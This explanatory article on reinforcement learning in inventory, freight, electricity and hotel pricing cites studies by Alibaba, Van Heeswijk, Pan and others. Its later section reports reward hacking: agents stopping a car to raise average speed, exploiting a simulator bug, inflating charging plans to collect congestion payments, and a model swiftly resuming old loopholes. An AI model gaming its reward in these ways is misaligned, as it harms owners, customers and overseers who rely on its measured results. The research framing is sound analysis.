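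In simulation, the new agent earned 17.8 per cent more reward than a newsvendor policy, while an agent trained with the old delivery model earned 9.6 per cent more. The new agent had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on the delivery model used in the test. The live trials are better evidence that the agent can beat Amazon's existing system, since reward rose significantly in both. They don't show how much the new delivery model contributed to the improvement, because the first agent ran in a separate trial.

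Some of the later gain may also come from holding more stock. If the trials measured reward with the training formula, the reported reward doesn't subtract the cost of storing the extra 11.1 per cent of stock in the second trial. Shoppers probably benefited, because higher sales suggest they found more products available. Andaz and colleagues don't report what the new ordering patterns cost suppliers.

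### How DeepStock structures its orders

Alibaba found that ordinary deep reinforcement learning was too sensitive to its training settings. DDPG and PPO each have at least ten settings to tune, and one DDPG training run on Alibaba's data took about 24 hours. Xie and colleagues made training easier by changing what the network's output means.

In the base-stock form, the network chooses a target for total stock, and the order is

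max(target − stock on hand and on order, 0)

If the target is 60 kettles, with 25 on the shelf and 15 on the way, the agent subtracts both from the target and orders 20. An untrained network that outputs an order directly might order another 60 when the warehouse is already full, but subtracting existing stock makes this mistake less likely. The network can still learn any ordering policy because its target can depend on current stock, unlike the target in an ordinary base-stock policy. The method also leaves the reward unchanged, whereas a penalty for departing from a reference policy alters it.

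In the coefficient form, the network outputs five numbers. Four are multipliers applied to measures of recent and forecast demand over short and long periods, the fifth is a constant, and the order is the sum of the results. For example, a multiplier of 2 on next week's forecast adds 60 units to the order for a product that sells 30 a week and 6,000 for one that sells 3,000, so one network can handle both products. Alibaba combines the two forms by using the multipliers to set the target.

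*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) also uses inventory theory to guide an Amazon agent. According to Xie and colleagues, its method penalises the agent for breaking known properties of the best policies, instead of changing the form of the agent's output.

Alibaba trained agents on 50,000 product histories of 90 days each and tested them on 5,000 later histories. The stockout rate is the percentage of days that end with no stock, and turnover time is roughly how many days an item stays in stock. The table shows each agent's results relative to DDPG with both forms. The last column combines the two measures using Alibaba's training weights, which count one percentage point of stockouts as much as two days of turnover time.

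| Training method and form | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, direct order | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.3 |
| DDPG, base stock | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.5 |
| DDPG, coefficients | +4.41 | −0.41 | +8.4 |
| Differentiable simulator, direct order | +2.10 | −1.25 | +3.0 |
| Differentiable simulator, base stock | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.6 |

With direct orders, training through the differentiable simulator worked far better than DDPG, but with both forms, DDPG was slightly better than the best version trained through the simulator. Alibaba had stopped testing PPO at this scale because it generally did worse than DDPG.

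These results don't show that DDPG is better in general. In small artificial tests with the base-stock form and ten training histories, the differentiable simulator's loss was 6.6 per cent above the best possible, against 7.5 per cent for DDPG. With five histories, DDPG did better (8.3 per cent against 9.7). Xie and colleagues suggest that the differentiable simulator fits a small set of histories too closely, but that may not explain the result on Alibaba's much larger data.

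### DeepStock in live use

In July 2024, Alibaba gave the agent control of 10 per cent of its imported products. Compared with the other 90 per cent, their stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and their turnover time by 9.53 days. Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems. Such products often improve anyway once a bad period ends, so the agent may not have caused the whole change.

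In April 2025, Alibaba extended the agent to all imported products and 87 per cent of domestic ones. Too few products remained under the old system for a fair comparison, so the company simulated what that system would have done with the actual lead times. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear difference in stockouts. Alibaba had previously used a simpler ordering method for the domestic products, which was easier to improve on.

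This evaluation compares real results for the new agent with simulated results for the old system, so an error in the simulator could look like an improvement. If the simulator overstated the old system's stock by a day, for example, that error would account for the whole gain on imported products. Simulating the new agent as well, and comparing its simulated results with its real ones, would reveal such an error.

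Assuming its stock was worth 5 billion yuan on average, Alibaba estimates that the agent reduced it by 350 million yuan. The annual saving is only about 13.3 million yuan because it counts just the cost of the capital that the extra stock had tied up.

By October 2025 the agent was ordering all the stock that Alibaba itself manages on Tmall, more than 100,000 products and over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. Rawat considers this the clearest public case of a learned policy running an entire replenishment operation, but cautions that the evidence comes from Alibaba and has had no independent audit. *ORPR* (2025) describes a smaller deployment at the Chinese retailer JD.com that began with a 30-day field experiment in September 2025 and covered 331 products by October.

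### An analysis of DeepStock's reward

Alibaba trains its agent on a weighted sum of stockout rate and turnover time instead of the textbook loss, because it is hard to put a price on a lost sale and the company can't observe how many sales it lost. This proxy reward is easier to measure, but it doesn't count how many customers leave without buying.

In the kettle example, one day in seven ends without stock, so the stockout rate is 14.3 per cent. Turnover time is total evening stock divided by total sales, 83 / 40, or 2.1 days. If each percentage point of stockouts counts as two days of turnover time, the combined loss is 30.6. Changing Friday's demand doesn't change the loss as long as all four kettles sell.

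| Friday's demand | Lost sales | Textbook loss | DeepStock's combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | £8.30 | 30.6 |
| 9 | 5 | £33.30 | 30.6 |
| 90 | 86 | £438.30 | 30.6 |

An agent trained on this reward could neglect the busiest days. Suppose a seller averages six kettle sales a day over 90 days, with a turnover time of ten days. For the same extra storage, the agent can prevent either a stockout on a promotion day, which would lose 50 sales, or stockouts on two quiet days, which would lose one sale each. Excluding storage, protecting the promotion day reduces the combined loss by about 3.1, while protecting the quiet days reduces it by about 4.5. The agent would therefore protect the quiet days and save £10 of profit instead of £250.

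Turnover time falls when sales rise, which gives the agent some reason to avoid large losses of sales, but in the example this effect is too small to change the choice. The agent also has little reason to reduce a shortage that it can't prevent completely, since cutting lost sales from 50 to 10 still leaves a stockout. Neither measure includes profit margins, so running out of an expensive product counts the same as running out of a cheap one.

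These are inferences from the formulas, and Xie and colleagues don't report such behaviour. Alibaba can also adjust the reward weights to suit its business aims, and it gives availability higher priority for bestsellers. But the published results don't rule out the problem. In April 2025, turnover time fell most for the fastest-selling domestic products, by about four days, while the average stockout rate stayed the same. Lost sales could still have risen if more stockouts happened on busy days.

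Alibaba could check this by comparing estimated lost sales before and after the rollout. It already estimates demand on stockout days for training, so it could also add the lost profit to the reward. The agent would then depend on the accuracy of those estimates, whereas stock records show directly whether a product ran out.

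## Agents that bid for work in markets without a central planner

In a market of competing bidders, each firm trains its own agent to maximise its own profit, and the agents' bids determine who does the work and at what price. No single company controls the rewards or the matching, whereas Alibaba chooses what to reward in its replenishment agent, and a ride-hailing platform sets the weights that match its drivers with riders.

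The evidence on such markets is weaker than the evidence on pricing, dispatch or stock. The freight and electricity studies described here are all simulations, so none reports a live market in which independent firms' agents learn to bid against one another. The advertising auctions at Meta and Alibaba are live, but the platforms run the bidding agents.

### One container, two prices

*Strategic bidding in freight transport using deep reinforcement learning* (Van Heeswijk, 2021) simulates a freight market with one shipper, one carrier and a broker. Every day the shipper bids a price for each container waiting at a depot, and the carrier asks a price for moving it. The two agents have no common controller, exchange no messages and never see each other's prices. The broker, which doesn't learn, picks the containers that fit on the carrier's service and have the largest total gap between bid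 and ask. It then charges the shipper the bid, pays the carrier the ask and keeps the difference.

Suppose moving a container costs the carrier £100 and the shipper would pay at most £200. Shipping it creates a gain of £100, and the prices determine how the three parties divide it.

| | Trade | Both hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Shipper's bid | £160 | £120 |
| Carrier's ask | £140 | £180 |
| Shipper's gain | £40 | £0 |
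| Carrier's gain | £40 | £0 |
| Broker's gain | £20 | £0 |

In the second column, the ask is higher than the bid, so the container stays at the depot and the whole £100 is lost, even though any price between £100 and £200 would have suited both sides.

If the agents' rewards were simply these gains, every failed container would score zero. An agent whose bids all failed would then have no way to tell that £190 was closer to success than £20. Van Heeswijk therefore added a penalty for failure, with a weight λ. The shipper's reward is

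limit − bid, if the container ships

−λ × (limit − bid), if it doesn't

and the carrier's is

ask − cost, if the container ships

−λ × (ask − cost), if it doesn't and the carrier had room to spare

The carrier gets no penalty if it has no spare capacity. With λ = 1, each agent in the second column scores −80. If the shipper raises its bid to £130, the container still doesn't ship, but the score improves to −70, so training still rewards the higher bid.

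This penalty, unlike potential-based shaping, changes which price is best. Suppose the carrier's asks are spread evenly between £100 and £200. A bid of £150 succeeds half the time and earns £50 when it does, for an average of £25, which is the most the shipper can make. A bid of £175 succeeds three times in four but earns only £25 when it does, for an average of £18.75. With λ = 1, £175 has the highest expected reward, so the penalty makes the agent bid too high and lowers its owner's average profit by £6.25 per bid.

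### How the agents divided the gains

Each agent uses a neural network that takes in a container's due date, distance and volume, along with a summary of the other containers waiting. The network outputs a mean price and a standard deviation, and the agent draws its price from the corresponding normal distribution. The agent updates its network with a policy-gradient method every 1,000 simulated days. A full run has 1,000 updates, or a million days of trading, which is too long for a real carrier to wait.

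In the simplest version, an identical container arrives each day, and the shipper's limit is twice the transport cost, as in the example. When both agents learned in the same way, they shipped 99 per cent of containers. By the end of the run, the shipper got 43 per cent of the gains and the carrier 48 per cent, leaving about 9 per cent for the broker. In the example, that would mean a bid of about £157 and an ask of about £148. Prices settled close together, though both agents kept a little randomness.

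Van Heeswijk compares these outcomes with the bargaining game's Nash equilibria, where neither side can gain by changing only its own price. Any common price from £100 to £200 is an equilibrium, so agents can come close to one no matter how unequal the division is.

With so many possible equilibria, the starting prices affect where the agents end up. In the version above, the shipper opened by bidding its limit and the carrier by asking only its cost. When the shipper instead opened with a bid of zero, its final share rose from 43 to 62 per cent and the carrier's fell to 32 per cent. The shipper also ended with a larger share when its penalty for failed containers was smaller. With the carrier's penalty weight kept at 1, the shipper ended with 68 per cent when it had no penalty and 33 per cent when its penalty weight was 5.

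### What happened when one side took more risk

Van Heeswijk then gave each agent one of three risk profiles, which differed in opening price, penalty for failure and learning speed. A bold agent opens with a price that favours its owner, receives a small penalty for failed containers and learns fast. The table gives the carrier's percentage share of the gains, followed by the shipper's.

| | Cautious shipper | Neutral shipper | Bold shipper |
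|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious carrier | 41 / 40 | 26 / 63 | 11 / 85 |
| Neutral carrier | 62 / 28 | 46 / 49 | 25 / 75 |
| Bold carrier | 82 / 14 | 81 / 18 | No trade |

An agent does better by being bold as long as the other side gives way. A shipper that faces a neutral carrier gets 28 per cent by being cautious and 75 per cent by being bold. If both are bold, the shipper opens too low and the carrier too high, and they fail to agree on any container. Without a penalty, every failure scores zero, so the agents have nothing to learn from and stay at their opening prices.

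Firms that choose their agents' settings are therefore playing a game of chicken. Two firms do reasonably well if both are moderate, but each then has a reason to become bold. Van Heeswijk concludes that a working market needs some form of reward shaping. But without a planner, nobody can make a firm keep a penalty that costs it money.

A more realistic version had up to ten containers a day with different sizes, distances and deadlines, and trade broke down more easily. When capacity was scarce, otherwise cautious agents with no penalty shipped 1 per cent of the freight that would have fitted, and when it was plentiful they shipped 13 per cent. The penalty raised these figures to 89 and 67 per cent. Opening both agents midway between expected cost and the expected limit raised them further, to 99 and 98 per cent. But with scarce capacity it also cut the carrier's share from 74 to 39 per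 cent, and a carrier would have little reason to agree to it because the extra freight didn't make up for the loss.

The study has only one shipper and one carrier, so neither can take its business elsewhere. With several carriers, one that held out for £180 could lose the container to a rival asking £150. Competition might therefore limit the rewards of boldness, but the study doesn't test this.

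### Why learning is unstable when everyone learns

When every participant learns, each agent got its past results against opponents that have since changed, as the kettle seller's rival did. More data doesn't solve this problem if most of it is out of date.

In the container example, suppose the shipper bids £170 and the carrier asks £130, and each has learned from past successes and failures roughly what the other's price is. Either could get a better deal by moving to the other's price. But if both move at once, the shipper bids £130, the carrier asks £170, and the container doesn't ship, because each agent was right about the other's old price but didn't account for the other changing it.

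Smaller steps help the agents settle on a price. If each agent moves a tenth of the way towards the other's current price in every round, the gap shrinks by a fifth each time and they meet at £150. If the shipper instead moves a fifth of the way, they meet at about £143, so the faster learner gets the better price. Van Heeswijk found the same pattern. The shipper's final share was 40 per cent when its learning rate was a tenth of the carrier's, and 48 per cent when its rate was five times the carrier's. At ten times the carrier's rate, the runs no longer settled reliably. Each firm thus has an incentive to make its own agent learn faster, even though the market works better when all of them learn slowly.

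Actor-critic methods had particular trouble because the critic estimates what a price is worth against an opponent that keeps changing. Of the three that van Heeswijk tried, one ended with no containers shipped, and another shipped nearly everything but at prices that gave the broker all the gains. The simpler policy-gradient methods, which learn directly from recent rewards, performed much better. This difference may not apply to larger markets, since many agents in the electricity simulations described next learned steady and profitable bids using PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), which are both actor-critic methods.

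### Households that trade electricity

A household with solar panels usually sells spare electricity to the grid for much less than its neighbours pay for grid electricity. If the retailer pays 5 cents a unit and charges 30, a household that sells to a neighbour at 18 cents earns 13 cents more per unit, and the neighbour saves 12. The retailer loses its 25-cent margin.

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a local electricity market with data from 1,200 Belgian households that have solar panels. Each simulated household also has a battery. Every 15 minutes, an auction collects the households' bids and offers and sets a single local price where supply meets demand. Households trade any remainder with the grid. Each household's agent sees only that household's battery level, its surplus or shortfall, and the grid's prices. The agent's reward is the household's profit from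 local and grid trades.

With learned policies, the average household's net electricity cost was between €0.69 and €0.77 a day, compared with €1.20 when households bid truthfully. Some of this saving may not be repeatable, because the agents with the highest average profit sold the energy their batteries held at the start and left them almost empty. If each simulated run begins with free stored energy, real households could get that part of the saving only once.

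Pan and colleagues also tested a fixed battery schedule, which charges from 11:00 to 15:00, when solar power is plentiful, and discharges from 18:00 to 22:00. A single household that followed it gained about €1.13 a day. The gain shrank as others copied the schedule, and became a loss once about 210 to 240 households used it, less than a fifth of the market. Their charging raised the midday price and their discharging lowered the evening price, until the difference no longer covered energy losses and battery wear. Neighbours who bought electricity in the evening benefited, and those who bought at midday paid more.

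It would be sensible for only some households to use the schedule. PPO agents with separate networks divided roles this way, with only some storing midday power for the evening, but none stored it when all households shared one network. Sharing a network makes training easier because every household's experience improves the same policy, but it also makes it harder for similar households to behave differently.

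### Holding back a power station

Large electricity auctions often pay every accepted generator the same price, which is the highest bid needed to meet demand. A small generator has good reason to bid its true cost, because a higher bid risks losing the sale and rarely changes the price. But a company with several power stations can gain by bidding too high for one of them to be accepted, because this can raise the price paid to the others.

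In a hypothetical electricity market, demand is 450 megawatts (MW). One company owns three 100 MW stations that cost £40 per megawatt-hour to run. Its rivals own 200 MW of capacity that costs £50 per megawatt-hour to run and 100 MW that costs £90.

| | All bid their cost | Company holds back one station |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-hour | £50 | £90 |
| Company's hourly profit | £3,000 | £10,000 |
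| Buyers' hourly bill | £22,500 | £40,500 |

The company sells a third less but more than triples its profit. Buyers pay £18,000 more an hour, of which £7,000 goes to the company, £8,000 to its rivals, and £3,000 to the extra cost of running more expensive stations. A company that owned just one of the £40 stations would gain nothing by this, because it would have no other station to sell from at the higher price.

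Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020), in *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, tested how much generating capacity a bidder must control before it can raise prices. They simulated the United Kingdom's 2018 electricity market, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. A DDPG agent set the bids for one company or a group of companies, and all the others bid their running costs. Prices rose by about 25 per cent once the agent controlled more than roughly 11 per cent of the country's capacity.

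A much larger price jump came somewhere between a group with 23,427 MW and one with 31,818 MW. Average prices stayed between £70 and £100 per megawatt-hour below the jump and were between £170 and £220 above it. The largest single company had only 14,763 MW, so the jump required three big companies to bid as one. Kell and colleagues gave each group a single agent from the start, so their results show what coordinated companies could do to prices, but not that separate agents would learn to coordinate.

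The largest group most often bid the maximum of £600, and its next most common bid was zero. In this kind of auction, high bids push up the price and zero bids ensure that the other plants sell at that price. A £150 cap on bids kept average prices between about £60 and £80, whatever the size of the group. The simulation covered a single year with no new investment, so it couldn't show whether a cap would discourage companies from building power stations.

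The choice of reward weakens these results. The agent's reward was the average electricity price, which Kell and colleagues regard as close to profit because a rejected bid earns nothing. But the formula they give doesn't include how much the company sold, so an agent doesn't directly lose reward when its bids are rejected. This could explain why the smallest company's agent bid £600 even more often than the largest group's. Kell and colleagues suggest instead that the small company could sometimes influence the price.

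They left it to future work to let companies offer less capacity instead of pricing it out of reach. The review *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* (2022) describes a simulation by Bakhshandeh and colleagues in which generators' agents learned to withhold capacity, which affected the market price.

Pan and colleagues trained agents for 66 generators separately on a model of the British grid, rewarding each agent with its own profit. In the auction for the next day's electricity, the agents settled on bids of about one and a half times their costs. They would have made more profit in total if they had all bid twice their costs, but a single generator gained nothing by bidding much higher alone. In the auction that corrects supply during the day, a generator that raised its bid tended to lose sales to rivals, and one group of agents ended up bidding only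 4 per cent above cost.

The gap between what generators could gain alone and what they could gain together was widest in the reserve market, where generators are paid to keep capacity ready for emergencies. No generator could gain more than £80,000 a day by raising its reserve bid alone, but all of them together could have gained £9.05 million. The separate agents captured only part of this, earning £0.56 million to £3.69 million a day more than truthful bidders. An agent that learns only from its own profit gets little feedback about a gain that depends on all the generators raising their bids at once. This evidence suggests that putting many power stations under one agent is riskier for buyers than giving each station its own agent.

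### Getting paid to relieve congestion

Some auction rules let agents earn more without raising their bids. In another of Pan and colleagues' simulations, firms manage batteries, and a local network operator pays them to reduce the load on a congested power line. Each firm's agent chooses when to charge its batteries and how much to ask for changing its charging plans, and its reward is the firm's profit.

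The agents kept their asking prices close to the minimum allowed. In some versions of the market, a firm could have earned more by charging about 3.2 times the minimum, because the higher price would have made up for the lower sales. But a small increase lost business to cheaper rivals. The agents learned by small adjustments, so they never got past the unprofitable prices in between.

The learning agents made money through their charging plans. Suppose a line can carry 10 MW and other customers use 9. If a firm plans to charge its batteries at 2 MW, the operator has to pay someone to cut demand by 1 MW. The firm can offer to charge at only 1 MW and collect the payment, even if it never needed the second megawatt. As learning agents took over, the share of hours in which the operator had to pay to relieve congestion rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent in the simulation with 24 firms, and from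 4.9 to 15.4 per cent with 34 firms. A real operator would probably pass the cost on to its customers.

Large generators may have a similar motive. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market* (2022), they may create congestion on purpose to influence the market price.

Pan and colleagues largely stopped the battery firms' tactic by calculating how much relief to buy without counting the charging that the agents had added. Both the operator's purchases and the agents' profits then fell sharply. That correction is easy in a simulation, where researchers can compare the same day with and without the learning agents, but a real operator would have to estimate how much a firm would have charged its batteries if nobody had been paying it to stop.

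## How an agent exploits a faulty reward, and what has been tried against it

The battery firms' agents made money for their owners at the network operator's expense. In other cases the owner also loses, either because the reward measures the wrong thing or because the agent never learned a policy that earns much reward. All three failures can produce the same odd prices, but they need different remedies, since a better reward won't help an agent that hasn't learned to earn the current one.

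### Telling the failures apart

If the mug seller's trained agent charges £12, the fault may lie in the training or in the reward. The seller can check which by comparing the agent's reward with what a trusted policy would earn, here a fixed price of £10. If the reward is long-run profit, the agent earns 154 a day and the fixed price earns 210, so the training failed because it missed a policy with a higher reward. If the reward is today's profit, the agent earns 132 and the fixed price earns 120, so the training worked and the reward is wrong. Even an agent that learns to charge £10 from a reward of long-run profit can leave buyers worse off, since they would prefer £8.

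*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows how easily people can mistake poor learning for a faulty reward. In its teaching example, an agent moves around a small grid with pits. When the researchers set the reward for entering a pit at +5, the agent headed for a pit although a better policy existed. When they raised the reward to +20, ending the game in the nearest pit became the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. The best policy changes at a reward of about 7.8. The agent's behaviour looked the same on both sides of that threshold, and the researchers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

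*Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Villarrubia-Martin, Rodriguez-Benitez and colleagues, 2025) shows how a pricing agent can harm people its reward leaves out. In one simulated scenario, 60 per cent of potential passengers travel on business and 40 per cent are students, who are much more sensitive to price. An agent that set every fare on the network was rewarded for profit, which was what its owner wanted. It learned well, earning a profit of 13,403 against 8,626 for random fares, but it priced out every student.

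When three separate operators each trained an agent on its own profit, the simplest method earned them 7,884 in total, less than random fares earned. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning among competitors and varied passengers. But competition can also push total profit below the random level when every agent has learned well, because each gains by undercutting the others. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether any operator could have earned more by changing only its own fares. With another method, the agents kept cutting fares in one training run and earned 2,503 in total, but earned 7,856 in another run. A difference that large suggests that problems with training at least partly explain the low profits.

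### Two hotels

*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, by Peiying Zhu and Sidi Chang, is the most thorough study of a suspect reward in pricing. It simulates two competing hotels, each with 100 rooms to sell for the same night over 30 days. Every day, each hotel chooses one of seven prices from 100 to 220. About seven potential guests arrive on a typical day, and each books Hotel A, Hotel B or neither.

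Hotel B follows a fixed rule, charging more as its rooms run out, the night approaches and the market strengthens. Hotel A uses a learning agent that observes the hotel's remaining rooms, the state of the market and how fast bookings are coming in. In later versions, it also observes Hotel B's last three prices. It never observes how many rooms Hotel B has left or what rule Hotel B follows.

The first agent, a DQN rewarded with revenue, ended up charging the lowest price, 100, every day. It filled 98 per cent of its rooms and earned 98.3 per available room, whereas Hotel B earned about 108 in the study's final test. The researchers then tried several repairs.

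More exploration stopped the complete collapse, but the agent still sold too cheaply. It filled about 95 per cent of its rooms at an average rate of about 109, earning roughly 104 per available room.

Next, they changed the learning update to add up five days of actual rewards, instead of one, before using an estimate of later rewards. This was meant to help the agent more easily connect selling a room cheaply now with having none left later. Revenue came close to Hotel B's in a pilot, but the agent used much the same mix of prices in every situation and had not learned to hold rooms back when they were scarce.

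A penalty for undercutting Hotel B worked better. Hotel A earned 107.7 to Hotel B's 107.1, but its mix of prices still differed from Hotel B's, and the researchers found the penalty brittle. Finally, they gave the agent a forecast of Hotel B's current price. The agent earned about 0.5 more than Hotel B but still favoured lower rates and higher occupancy.

### The repair

Zhu and Chang trace the problem to what Hotel A can't observe. Even when everything Hotel A can see is the same, Hotel B might charge 120 if it has many rooms left, 140 if it has some and 160 if it has few. When Zhu and Chang trained a network to predict Hotel B's price from what Hotel A observes, it was right 76.9 per cent of the time. Adding the number of rooms Hotel B had left to the network's inputs raised this to 95.5 per cent.

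An agent that always copies the most likely price will therefore use common prices too often. In one test, such an agent matched Hotel B's price on 78.1 per cent of days. Another agent drew its price at random according to the predicted probabilities. It matched on 69.5 per cent of days, but its overall mix of prices was closer to Hotel B's.

The repair starts with a network trained on past prices to predict the probability of each price Hotel B might charge. The researchers freeze this network and train a second one to set Hotel A's prices. Its daily reward is

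price × rooms sold / 100 − β × D

where D measures how far the agent's own price probabilities have drifted from the predicted ones. If π(a) is the agent's probability of charging price a, and m(a) is the predicted probability, then

D = Σ π(a) × ln [ π(a) / m(a) ], summed over all prices a

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

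Suppose the predicted probabilities are 50 per cent for a price of 120, 30 per cent for 140 and 20 per cent for 160. An agent that always charges 120 has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.5), or 0.69. With β at 30, the value in the study's main test, it loses 20.8 from that day's reward. Selling a room at 140 adds 1.4, so the penalty cancels the revenue from about 15 rooms. If the agent instead chooses the three prices with probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, the penalty is about 0.6, less than the revenue from half a room.

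| | Revenue per available room | Rooms filled | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 98.3 | 98% | 100 |
| More exploration | about 104 | about 95% | about 109 |
| Repaired agent | 108.2 | 77.1% | 140.3 |
| Hotel B, against the repaired agent | 108.1 | 76.8% | 140.7 |

In a separate comparison, the earnings gap between the agent and Hotel B depended on the size of β. The agent earned 3.7 less than Hotel B when there was no penalty, 0.9 less when β was 1, and almost the same when β was 30.

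### Was the reward at fault?

*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* presents the failures as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a revenue target led the agent into a shortcut. The results only partly support this. An agent that hacks its reward should score well on it, but the first agent scored about 9 per cent lower than the final one on the quantity it was trained to increase.

Zhu and Chang's follow-up, *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026), strengthens the case for poor learning as the explanation. They replaced DQN with three versions of PPO, all rewarded with revenue alone. One had a memory of earlier days, and another had a critic that could observe Hotel B's remaining rooms during training. The three agents earned 93.6 to 95.0 per available room, against 108.1 for the repaired agent. The basic PPO agent filled 73 per cent of its rooms at an average rate of 128.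 It sold fewer rooms than the repaired agent and charged less for them, which a revenue reward gives an agent no reason to do.

An agent that only copied Hotel B's pricing, with no reward at all, earned 107.9. A PPO agent that started with the same kind of copying and then trained on revenue ended at about 96, so training on revenue apparently reduced its revenue.

The penalty probably helped mainly by keeping the agent near prices that already worked. In the two-hotel market, Zhu and Chang found no clear difference between the repaired agent and the pure copy. When Hotel A had 120 rooms instead of 100, and so needed to price differently from its rival, revenue per available room was 92.0 with the repaired agent and 91.3 with the pure copy. The gain from reinforcement learning, 0.76 (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 1.40), is probably real but less than 1 per cent.

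Some of the other rejected versions earned more than Hotel B. The agent with the undercutting penalty was 0.6 ahead, and the one that always copied the most likely price was 1.8 ahead. Both versions would largely satisfy an owner who wanted revenue, but the researchers counted them as failures because they wanted Hotel A to price like Hotel B.

Such an owner still has reason to be cautious. Hotel B's rule never responds directly to Hotel A's price, so undercutting can't start a price war in the simulation, whereas a real rival might retaliate. Simulated revenue is then a proxy for revenue in a real market, and a policy that looks profitable in training could prove expensive in practice.

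Guests would prefer the agent with more exploration, which charged 109 on average and filled nearly all its rooms, while the repaired agent charged 140 and left almost a quarter empty. The repair penalises an agent for charging much less than a rival usually does, which is how hotels compete for guests. When Zhu and Chang removed Hotel B and let two trained agents compete without further learning, average rates stayed at about 139. They acknowledge that if the original prices are collusive, their method will preserve them. A hotel that adopts it needs to check where those prices came from before using them as a standard.

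### When more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied agents that learned to exploit a faulty reward, unlike the hotel agents, which mostly learned too little. They introduced the classification of faulty rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, and built nine examples across four simulations, covering road traffic, epidemic response, insulin doses and a video game. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

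Five of the nine rewards led to policies that did badly on the true objective. In four of those cases, the agent switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour as the network grew, and the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell sharply.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a busy motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is a short commute, as in the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road.

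Stopping one car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy reward. Suppose nine cars slow to 50 miles an hour to let a tenth in at 40, for an average of 49. If the tenth car stops instead and the other nine drive at 60, the average rises to 54, even though the tenth car never arrives. A small network may be unable to represent a policy that stops at the right moment, in which case tests on small agents would not reveal the exploit.

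Greater capability did not always reduce the true reward. In the video game, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents also found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward remained strongly correlated even as agents exploited the proxy. In one traffic test, agents with finer control over their acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. A retailer that moves from ten price bands to a hundred gives its agent similar extra freedom, but the traffic result may not apply to pricing.

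Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. They measured how differently a new policy would act from a trusted policy with acceptable results in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 89 per cent on a traffic task and 45 per cent on the epidemic task. Another scored 88 per cent on the epidemic task but 57 per cent on a traffic task. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and each task had only 10 to 23 policies to test. A company that relied on one of these detectors would not know in advance whether it suited the problem.

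### Evidence from 2026

More recent work suggests that an agent can return quickly to an old exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained a model on a reward with three known families of loophole. Exploitation took 164 training steps to reach a sustained rate of 0.25. The researchers then switched to a correct reward for 80 steps, and the rate fell to 0.03. When they restored the faulty reward, exploitation was back at 0.25 after 22 steps.

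Closing individual loopholes had limited value in the same experiments. With two of the three blocked, the model concentrated on the one that still earned reward. The setting was not a market, but a retailer might correct a pricing reward, have trouble with the new release and go back to the old reward for a week. If its agent behaves like the model in the experiments, the old exploit could return well before anyone expects it.

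*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. It separates agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that get past limits the designer thought the environment imposed. The stationary plane belongs in the second group because the fault lay in the simulator. So do the household batteries that earned extra profit by selling the energy they held at the start of each run. In both cases, correcting the simulator is a more direct remedy than rewriting the reward.

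Dharna and colleagues argue that large pre-trained models have not solved either problem and can make both worse. They chose their cases for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such failures happen, but it does show that experienced researchers still fail to anticipate them.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the training reward. For the mug seller, that means tracking repeat purchases even if the agent is trained on today's profit. This takes little extra work and would reveal the difference between £10 and £12, but only once customers have had time to come back.

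### Limits on what the agent can do

The simplest remedy is to remove dangerous actions. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues let the rail agents change a fare by at most 25 per cent at each step, partly to match business practice and partly to keep training stable.

Even with a limit on each change, a price can keep rising. A fare of £40 that rises by 25 per cent five times in a row reaches £122. The simulation had no upper limit on fares, so the agent that priced out the students could do so without breaking the rules. A ceiling would have prevented this, as the £150 cap did in the simulated electricity auction.

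Fixed limits are easy to explain and check, and they hold however badly the agent has learned. But a price ceiling set for an ordinary week may leave a train overcrowded on a holiday, and a price floor may stop a shop from clearing old stock. Limits also do not correct mistakes inside the permitted range, such as the mug seller's £12 price.

### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

Some limits concern results that no single action determines, such as the average wait for a driver or the share of days without stock. The designer can then ask for as much reward as possible, provided that an average cost C stays at or below a limit d. The usual method combines the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

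L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × [ C(π) − d ]

Here R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected cost, and λ is a penalty weight that can't be negative. The agent adjusts its policy to raise L. After each round of training, the program adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × [ measured cost − d ])

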